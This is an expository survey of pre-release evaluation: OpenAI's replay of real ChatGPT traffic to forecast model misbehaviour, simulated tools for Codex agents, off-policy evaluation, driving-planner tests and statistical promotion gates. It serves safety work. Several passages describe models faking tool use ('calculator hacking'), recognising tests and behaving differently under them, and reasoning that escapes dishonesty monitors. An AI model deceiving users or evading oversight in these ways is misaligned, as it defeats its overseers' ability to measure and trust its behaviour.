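The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed identifying details. They delete the old model's reply to each message and everything after it, then have the candidate model write a new reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A separate grading model, with fixed instructions, then checks each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a particular fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. If the company releases the model,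 the researchers apply the same checks to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

In their notation, X is the candidate and Y is the older model. The simulated rate of a fault c, written r_c(X → Y), is a prediction of r_c(X), the rate once X is in use.

Replay resembles live shadowing, since the candidate answers real messages and nobody receives the answers. In both cases the baseline wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and nobody learns how the user would have responded to the candidate. Replay's advantage is that a developer can test many candidates on the same conversations. But it cannot detect a broken live feed or a slow response, and stored conversations go out of date.

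The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

### Forecasts for 20 behaviours

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. These included forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

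Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use the later forecasts, which the team made after the release but could not have fitted to the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The summary also reports that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

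A forecast is worth the effort only if it beats simpler ones. The simplest is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. The other rival was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation was closer in 6 of the 9 categories that the researchers could compare, and the average difference was just statistically significant. However, the researchers had corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count this as confirmation. The original forecasts from March had not clearly beaten either rival.

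The simulation did better at predicting large changes. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of a category of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. This is the study's most favourable comparison, but a developer can't know which rates changed that much until after release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

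The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. This was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, the automated audit found the problem, so the method would have revealed it before users encountered it.

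For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so a gate that relied on the prediction would have registered a large improvement when the behaviour had become about three times as common.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. For any one behaviour, the ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product:

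r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket compares the same model in the same simulation on older and newer conversations, so any difference comes from the conversations. The second compares the simulation with the real service, using the same model and period. The two errors can cancel out, so the forecast can look perfect even if the older conversations halve the rate and the simulation doubles it.

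The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched the real service exactly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of these errors was that they had generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. As with the kidney images in Toronto, a difference in the surrounding software did more damage than a change in the cases.

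Changes in the conversations could still matter more for other releases. The four models were closely related, and the researchers warn that a major new ability could change what people ask for. Even while a single model was in service, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The researchers drew the conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

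OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could occur almost 500 times a day. Larger samples lower the limit but take more resources, and how much more depends on how much evidence a promotion needs. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests, which look for rare and severe failures directly.

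The forecasts also depend on the grading model, which looks for dishonesty by reading the candidate's written reasoning. That reasoning may show that the candidate knew a statement was false. In September 2026 the publication Transformer reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, was much harder to monitor. If a model's reasoning stops showing signs of dishonesty, the grader will miss the dishonesty both in the simulation and after release. The forecast could then match the measured rate even though both were far too low.

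Outside auditors don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations or, usually, the model's reasoning. The researchers tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but estimates from the public conversations correctly identified the better of two models only 64 percent of the time.

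### Whether a model can recognise the replay

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's tendency to recognise, or suspect, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only under test would pass an obvious one. Real conversations contain fewer clues than invented ones, and Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
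| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

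These results cover the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a candidate might notice that they do not sound like its own. The published measurements do not test this. A model may also have suspicions that it does not write down, so a low rate of suspicion in its written reasoning does not show that it has none.

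### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final stretch of each. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible result. It could draw on the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. It could also actually run some commands on the copied code.

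To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the simulation also showed it misbehaving more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

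OpenAI has continued to use the method for coding agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and that its monitors raised about half as many serious warnings as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, a convincing result may still be wrong. The judge in the realism test was the same model as the simulator, so it might make the same mistakes about how a tool behaves. The original run also helps less when the candidate acts very differently from the old agent. If the old agent edited a file and the new one deletes it, the log doesn't show what the deletion would have done, so the simulator has to guess.

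## Estimating the results of actions that were never taken

Every shadow log, like that coding agent's, is missing the outcomes of the candidate's choices wherever they differed from the baseline's.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data gathered while one policy acted to estimate statistically how well another policy would perform.

### Reweighting a single decision

Suppose the warehouse arm can lift a certain kind of box from above or from the side. The baseline chooses at random, lifting from above 80 percent of the time and from the side 20 percent. The candidate would lift from above 40 percent of the time and from the side 60 percent. In a log of 1,000 picks, 780 of the 800 lifts from above succeeded, as did 198 of the 200 from the side.

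The operator can correct for the different mix by counting each pick in proportion to how much more often the candidate would have made it. This *importance weight* is

w = C(a | s) / B(a | s)

A lift from above has a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and a lift from the side has a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The candidate's estimated success rate is

(0.5 × 780 + 3 × 198) / 1,000 = 98.4 percent

The baseline's own rate was 97.8 percent. The method is right on average because the baseline's probabilities cancel. If r(s, a) is the average result of action a in situation s, then

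Σₐ B(a | s) · w · r(s, a) = Σₐ C(a | s) · r(s, a)

The right-hand side is the candidate's average result. The cancellation requires *coverage*, meaning the baseline must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. If the baseline never lifts from the side, the weight for that action has a zero in the denominator, and a longer log doesn't help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that the ratio can be infinite when the logging policy lacks randomness. A baseline that always takes its top-ranked action therefore fails the condition wherever the candidate disagrees with it, and many shadow runs have such a baseline.

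Even with coverage, reweighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* is a rough measure of the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here it is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 logged picks give about as much information as 500 picks by the candidate itself.

For single decisions this is often acceptable, and Jiang and Xie note that companies use the method in practice. It also suits a language model that answers one question at a time. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, used logged answers to evaluate a policy that draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. An answer's chance of winning is at most N times its chance of coming up in a single draw, so no weight exceeds N. On school mathematics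 problems, the winner's rating kept rising with N, but its accuracy could peak and then fall. One of their selection rules picks the N with the highest cautious estimate of improvement, and falls back to a single draw if no such estimate is above zero.

### Multiplying the weights over a sequence

A run of T decisions has a weight too. Its probability under either policy is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The pile on the belt responds to a given grip in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the responses cancel and leave

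W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

The operator multiplies each run's total result by W and averages over the log. This needs no model of how packages move, but the variance grows very quickly as runs get longer. In the example with two grips, w² averages 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. If the steps are independent, W² averages 2 to the power T. The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by that average, so for runs of ten picks it is about a thousandth of the number of runs. A million logged runs of 20 picks give about as much information as one run by the candidate. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth in fields including chemistry and climate science.

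Policies that nearly always agree have the same problem over long runs. Suppose the candidate always takes one definite action, and the baseline takes the same one 95 percent of the time, independently at each step. The two agree throughout a run of 100 steps with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

Only about 0.6 percent of the logged runs get any weight, or about 59 out of 10,000, and each of those has a weight of about 169. If the candidate fails in 2.5 percent of runs, those 59 would contain one or two failures.

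That is the favourable case, in which the baseline varies its actions at random. If the baseline has no randomness, and the 5 percent of disagreements come from particular situations that the two policies judge differently, coverage fails. The runs with full agreement are then the ones where no disputed situation came up, so their results are poor evidence about the candidate. Chen and colleagues show that the ratio does not exist if the candidate can make a transition that the baseline cannot, so one uncovered step spoils the calculation for a whole run. They find this problem in the logs of language-model agents, which often lack the actions or tool states that a new agent would produce.

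An operator may not even be able to tell from the log how bad the problem is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance of W is 2.8 for runs of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps, about 73,000 for 32 and 5.8 billion for 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the runs with enormous weights, which account for nearly all of the variance, are so rare that none appeared in the sample. For the same reason, an effective sample size computed from a log can be misleadingly high.

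Jiang and Xie give a bound on the error. If M is the largest weight any single step can have and n is the number of runs, the error is at most proportional to

√(Mᵀ / n)

When M is 1.01, a 100-step run needs about 2.7 times as much data as a single decision, but when M is 3, no log would be long enough. Weighting whole runs is therefore practical only for short runs or for candidates that barely differ from the baseline.

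### Models of the missing outcomes

Some of this variance is avoidable. Jiang and Xie describe a machine with one state and two actions, and a log of actions chosen at random. To evaluate the policy "always take the first action", importance weighting can use only runs that contain no other action, and these are rare. But one could instead average the results of the first action wherever it appears. Weighting whole runs ignores that different histories lead to the same situation.

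Methods that use this fact learn a *value function* Q(s, a), the total result to expect if the system takes action a in situation s and the candidate makes every later choice. *Fitted Q-evaluation* starts with a guess and repeatedly fits Q to the logged result plus the current estimate for the next situation:

Q(s, a) ← r + Q(s′, the candidate's action in s′)

Such a method needs each relevant pair of situation and action to appear somewhere in the log, but it doesn't need whole runs that match the candidate's. It does assume that the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next, and that the model can represent the true values. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method can be badly biased where the log has poor coverage.

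A *doubly robust* estimator combines a model with importance weights. For one decision it is

estimate = (model's prediction for the candidate) + average of w × (actual result − predicted result)

Suppose a poor model of the arm predicts a 95 percent success rate for both grips. Lifts from above succeeded 20 more times than predicted, and lifts from the side 8 more times. The correction is (0.5 × 20 + 3 × 8) / 1,000 = 3.4 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 98.4 percent. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the method to sequences. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the method is unbiased if either the logging probabilities are known or the model is correct. A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole results.

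But the weights still multiply over long runs, and the correction cannot account for actions that are missing from the log. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested several estimators on simulated robots with runs of up to 1,000 steps. The policy under evaluation chose nine tenths of the logged actions, and the rest were random. Even so, the classic weighting methods were unreliable, and their estimates shrank towards zero or varied wildly.

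When a candidate policy uses a model to choose actions, the model's scores can also be accurate for the average logged action but wrong for the actions the candidate prefers. In *FSPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a controller that adjusts the training of a language model and relies on predictions of which adjustments are risky. When the predictions came from runs under a different controller, their calibration error on the new controller's choices rose from 0.041 to 0.108 as the two controllers diverged.

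### Small mistakes that lead off the log

Each pick changes the next pile, so a single departure from the baseline can leave the candidate permanently in situations the log doesn't cover. The candidate is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the logged situations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss a bound for a learner that copies an expert. It can be read as a statement about shadow mode, with the baseline as the expert. Let ε be the candidate's rate of disagreement in the situations the baseline reaches, and let each step cost at most 1. A first mistake may come at any step and may spoil all the steps after it, so over T steps

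extra cost ≤ T² · ε

With a disagreement rate of 0.1 percent and runs of 100 steps, isolated mistakes would add up to 0.1 per run, but the bound allows a total of 10, and the total does get that high on some problems.

In *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, the learner acts and the expert says what it would have done in the resulting situations. The learner trains on those answers together with all earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes u · T · ε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake can ruin the run, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

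With this remedy, the learner no longer runs purely in shadow mode, because the expert can correct only the situations that the learner reaches. In the early rounds, DAgger can mix the expert's and learner's policies, with the learner's share rising over time, as λ does in the probation formula. People who take over when a robot falters provide the same kind of correction.

Later work shows that the T² penalty can be avoided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which is large when the learner gives the expert's action a low probability. If the expert's behaviour is fixed and lies within what the learner can represent, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the penalty grows only linearly with T, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward of a run has a fixed limit. Experiments with a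 simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this.

Those guarantees depend on matching the expert's exact action. A learner can do that when it has only a few actions to choose from, but hardly when it must set a motor command that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some systems with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the length of the run. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the expert's data. A smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert closely enough will make one of the two unstable. In a simulation of such a system, plain imitation ended up further off course than random commands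 did.

This worst case does not describe every robot. Simchowitz and colleagues list exceptions, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and data in which the expert's runs are sufficiently varied. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues then proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that committing to several actions at a time prevents the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can keep feeding its own errors back into the system, so reacting less often can help. If the system is unstable without feedback, changing the policy isn't enough and the data have to change.

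### Recorded drives and simulated driving

Research on self-driving cars has directly measured the gap. In an *open-loop* test, a planner receives the sensor data of a recorded drive and proposes a path, but as in shadow mode, its proposal doesn't affect the data that follows. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner steers the car, usually in a simulator, so its moves change the sensor data it receives next.

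*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both ways. The oldest open-loop score is the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. For seven planners, the paper compares this distance with the score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving, but the seven pairs of figures in its table give only about −0.14. With so few planners, either value could easily be chance.

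A better open-loop score helps a great deal. *NAVSIM* (2024) rolls the proposed path forward for four seconds in a simplified simulation and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop, because the planner plans once and the other traffic does not react. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the Bench2Drive score.

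The exceptions matter to anyone who would use the score as a gate. SafeDrive had the best open-loop figures for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and it ranked third overall, but it came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses little, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Progress along the route correlated more strongly with the closed-loop ranking (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). Nearly all the planners had almost the same collision score, so the weaker correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant.

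Recorded traffic also hides a planner's faults. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car stays on its recorded path, while a real driver might brake or swerve.

*NAVSIM*'s own tests are consistent with errors building up over time, because its open-loop score agreed better with closed-loop driving when the researchers cut the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage to capture some of this build-up. Before the test, the researchers generate artificial camera views from positions near the recorded route, with varied headings and speeds. The planner first proposes a path from the real recording. It then plans again from the artificial views, and the views closest to where its first path ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

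Across 83 planners, this score accounted for 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best single-stage score. Distance from the human path was almost unrelated to closed-loop scores. The method needed 13 planning calls per scene, while the full simulation needed 80. However, the planners received perfect information about the road and traffic, so the figures do not show how well the method ranks planners that rely on cameras.

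Another experiment by Cao and colleagues separates the effect of leaving the recorded path from the effect of artificial images. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same views, but 44.2 on artificial views from shifted positions. Most of the drop came from being slightly off the human driver's path, and a shadow run would never have revealed it.

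All these comparisons use simulator results as the ground truth, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about real roads. The result also depends on which planners are compared. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well among planners of the same design, but not across designs. If that holds generally, recorded drives are better evidence about a retrained version of the same planner than about a new kind of planner.

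### Getting the missing evidence

An accurate simulator can supply outcomes that the log lacks. Some recent simulators, such as AlpaSim, generate realistic camera images for the planner to drive on. However, a simulator learned from the log is unreliable where the log has little data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old policy almost never enters a harmful region. Errors there barely affect the learned model's average accuracy, so the model may predict a large reward in that region. A new policy that plans with the model then goes there. The paper's remedy is to keep each new policy close to the old one, where the model has data.

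A small number of real trials can fill the gaps directly, especially if the operator chooses where to spend them. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add a limited budget of test runs to an existing log. They measure the mismatch between the data and the candidate as

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

Here d is the share of time the candidate would spend on each situation-action pair, and q is that pair's share of the combined data. Ψ equals 1 when d and q match exactly, and the paper's bound on the mean squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

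Suppose the candidate would spend 10 percent of its time handling soft bags, which make up 0.1 percent of the log. If the data otherwise match, Ψ is about 10.8. Adding more baseline logs would leave Ψ at 10.8, but adding test runs that deal only with soft bags, until they make up 5 percent of the combined data, would lower it to about 1.05. Real test runs are less efficient because a system may have to pass through familiar situations to reach the rare ones, and the method takes that into account. The method gave more accurate estimates than the logs alone in two simulated tasks and in a driving study based on Waymo's recordings.

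The baseline can also explore a little while it works. Jiang and Xie note that companies often add a little randomness to recommendation-style systems so that they can later use the logs to evaluate other policies. For robots, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection, so that the data show how the expert recovers from small errors. They prove that this keeps the error from growing exponentially if the expert can recover. On one simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

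Random grips put real packages at risk, but one log of them can help evaluate many later candidates, whereas a trial of one candidate mainly provides evidence about that candidate.

How the operator randomises between the two policies matters as much as how often the arm uses the candidate. If the arm picks a policy at random at each of 100 steps, with a 1 percent chance of picking the candidate, a run in which the candidate makes every choice practically never occurs. If the arm picks once at the start of each run, with the same 1 percent chance, the candidate controls about one run in a hundred from start to finish, however long the runs are.

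## How much evidence a promotion needs

A gate that decides from trial results is a statistical test. It promotes a candidate only if the results would be unlikely for one that is not good enough. The designer chooses how unlikely by setting δ, the largest acceptable chance of promoting a candidate that falls short. At δ = 0.05, such a candidate has at most a one in twenty chance of passing.

Some gates instead promote a candidate unless its results are significantly worse than the baseline's. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that this differs from a test of *non-inferiority*, which promotes a candidate only if the results rule out a loss larger than a set tolerance. Suppose the warehouse arm tries its new grasp 20 times without a failure. Its results can't be significantly worse than those of the old grasp, which fails on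 2.5 percent of picks. But a grasp that fails 14 percent of the time has a one in twenty chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. On this evidence, the first kind of gate would promote the new grasp, while a gate that requires non-inferiority would keep the old one.

### Ruling out rare failures

If a candidate fails at rate p and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

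95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

OpenAI expected its replay experiments to measure failure rates as low as 1 in 200,000. Ruling out that rate takes about 600,000 trials without a failure, or 600 days for the warehouse arm at 1,000 trial picks a day. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n and the requirement to about 950,000 trials. These figures hold only if the operator fixes the number of trials in advance.

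Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

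Most good candidates would still fail this test. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A longer trial that tolerates some deaths would pass more good candidates but require far more driving. Cars 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of being shown to be at least as safe. No developer can gather that much evidence before release, so gates for severe failures have to rely on more common events, such as minor crashes, and on the assumption that the rates of the two are correlated.

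### A lower bound on the candidate's value

When the question is average performance, a gate can compare the baseline's value with a lower confidence bound on the candidate's. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built such a gate for policies that make a sequence of decisions:

1. Set aside four fifths of the logged runs for testing.
2. Search the remaining fifth for a single candidate that seems likely to pass the test.
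3. Use the test runs once, with importance weights, to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value.
4. Promote the candidate if the bound reaches a chosen minimum, such as the baseline's value. Otherwise report that no solution was found and keep the baseline.

With few runs, the search tends to find a policy that scores very well on the training runs and then fails the test. One version of the search therefore tries only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, as in the probation formula, and uses the training runs to choose the new policy's share.

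The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also uses to test language models against a safety limit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ observed average − (range of scores) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the baseline's average is known, and the candidate's observed average is 0.02 higher. The candidate passes once the margin after the minus sign shrinks to 0.02. With δ = 0.05, this takes

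n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 3,750 cases

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many cases. The number also quadruples if the baseline's average is unknown and the operator has to score both policies on each case, because the difference between two scores runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score. With 3,750 cases, a candidate whose true gain is exactly 0.02 will fail about half the time, because its observed gain is about as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it.

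Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the scores vary. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) describes an alternative by Maurer and Pontil that uses the observed variance but does worse when there are few observations. For the same gain of 0.02, Maurer and Pontil's bound needs about 820 cases if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the scores are 0 and half are 1, it needs about 5,400, which is more than Hoeffding's inequality needs.

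Thomas and colleagues also tried two less strict methods, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty. In 100,000 simulated trials on skewed data with δ = 0.05, their strict bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong in less than 5 percent of trials and the bootstrap in about 5 percent. They call a gate that uses either method "semi-safe", because the real error rate can exceed δ for some kinds of data.

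### What wide weights do to the bound

All these figures are for scores between 0 and 1. If the operator evaluates the candidate from the baseline's log, the scores are multiplied by importance weights. With a largest weight of M, the range is M times as wide and the required number of cases is M² times as large. The earlier example with two grips had a largest weight of 3, which raises the requirement from 3,750 cases to about 34,000. For runs of ten such picks, the largest weight is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 13 trillion runs.

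The same three researchers measured the effect in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They used 100,000 runs of one policy to evaluate another for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true value had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted result was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound was about −5.8 million because a single weighted result could in theory exceed a billion, although the largest in the data was about 316.

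They addressed this by capping each weighted result, in this case at around 100. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true value. The bound came to 0.154. They used a twentieth of the runs to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, because the guarantee holds only if the cap is chosen without looking at the data it applies to.

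The same reasoning makes missing coverage less serious. The weighted average leaves out the results of any action the baseline never took, so the estimate is too low as long as scores cannot be negative. The gate may therefore hold back a good candidate, but missing coverage does not help a bad one pass.

### Checking the results early

If an operator who needs 3,750 cases checks the results every day and promotes the candidate as soon as an ordinary test passes, the risk of a false positive rises above the test's stated error rate. Chance moves the running average up and down, and each check is another opportunity for it to be temporarily high enough to pass. If two policies are equally good, a standard test with a 5 percent error rate will show a difference about 14 percent of the time with five evenly spaced checks, and about 19 percent with ten. With unlimited checks, it is certain to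 show one eventually.

A *sequential test* stays valid however often the operator looks and whenever the trial stops. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses one as a gate for agents that edit their own instructions. The test runs the baseline and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On the rest it places imaginary bets that the candidate will win. The capital K starts at 1 and changes after each bet:

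K becomes 1.5 × K if only the candidate is right, and 0.5 × K if only the baseline is right

If the candidate is no better than the baseline, it wins at most half of these bets, so K doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of K ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate promotes the candidate when K reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, or ten if there is one loss. If the problems run out first, the baseline stays.

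The size of the bet determines which improvements the gate can detect. With bets of half the capital, K tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63 percent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 percent is an improvement but will usually fail, even in a very long trial. With bets of a fifth of the capital, that candidate would typically pass after about 150 disagreements.

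ZayxShawn tested the sequential gate on small language models solving school maths problems, and gave them one harmful instruction whose removal would be a large, known improvement. The usual rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score on 40 reused problems, made three or more changes per run on average, and between 30 and 42 percent of those changes brought no improvement on fresh problems. The gate accepted only the real improvement in each of the five runs, and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. A fixed-length test did just as well, because the improvement was so obvious. With a milder harmful instruction, the gate gained 14 percentage points, while the usual rule gained 18 but also accepted some useless and harmful edits.

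### Testing many candidates

ZayxShawn's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If an operator tests two bad candidates at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10 percent, and with 20 independent tests it can be 64 percent. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing only one candidate on the reserved data. The other standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of candidates. With Hoeffding's inequality, the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so testing 20 candidates instead of one doubles it, from about 3,750 to 7,500 per candidate.

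When good candidates are rare, most promotions can be mistakes even if the gate meets its stated error rate for every candidate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are real improvements and the gate passes 8 of them. If it also passes 5 percent of the other 990, it promotes about 50 that are no better than the baseline, so about six in seven promotions are mistakes.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is harder when nobody knows how many candidates there will be. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new candidate a smaller share of a fixed total error, so that the shares never add up to more than the total. Later candidates therefore need stronger evidence, and the gate may keep the baseline indefinitely. Error also accumulates over repeated promotions. Thomas's *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017) corrected the bound for k rounds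 from 2δ to kδ. Reusing test data adds to the problem, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) treats this reuse as another case of multiple comparisons.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping with a correction for testing many candidates. Its method, BranchCert, compares a batch of edited programs with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. It runs the tasks in random order, so those finished at any point are a fair sample of the whole set. It runs the current program only once per task and reuses the result in every comparison. It stops when it can identify a candidate that meets the requirements or conclude that none does. If the budget runs out first, it keeps the current program. The chance of either wrong verdict is at most δ/2.

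A promotion can require different results on different groups of tasks, such as a gain on one and no loss on another. Requiring a pass on every group does not raise the risk of promoting a bad candidate, because it must still pass the test on the group where it is bad. The extra requirements do make a good candidate less likely to pass.

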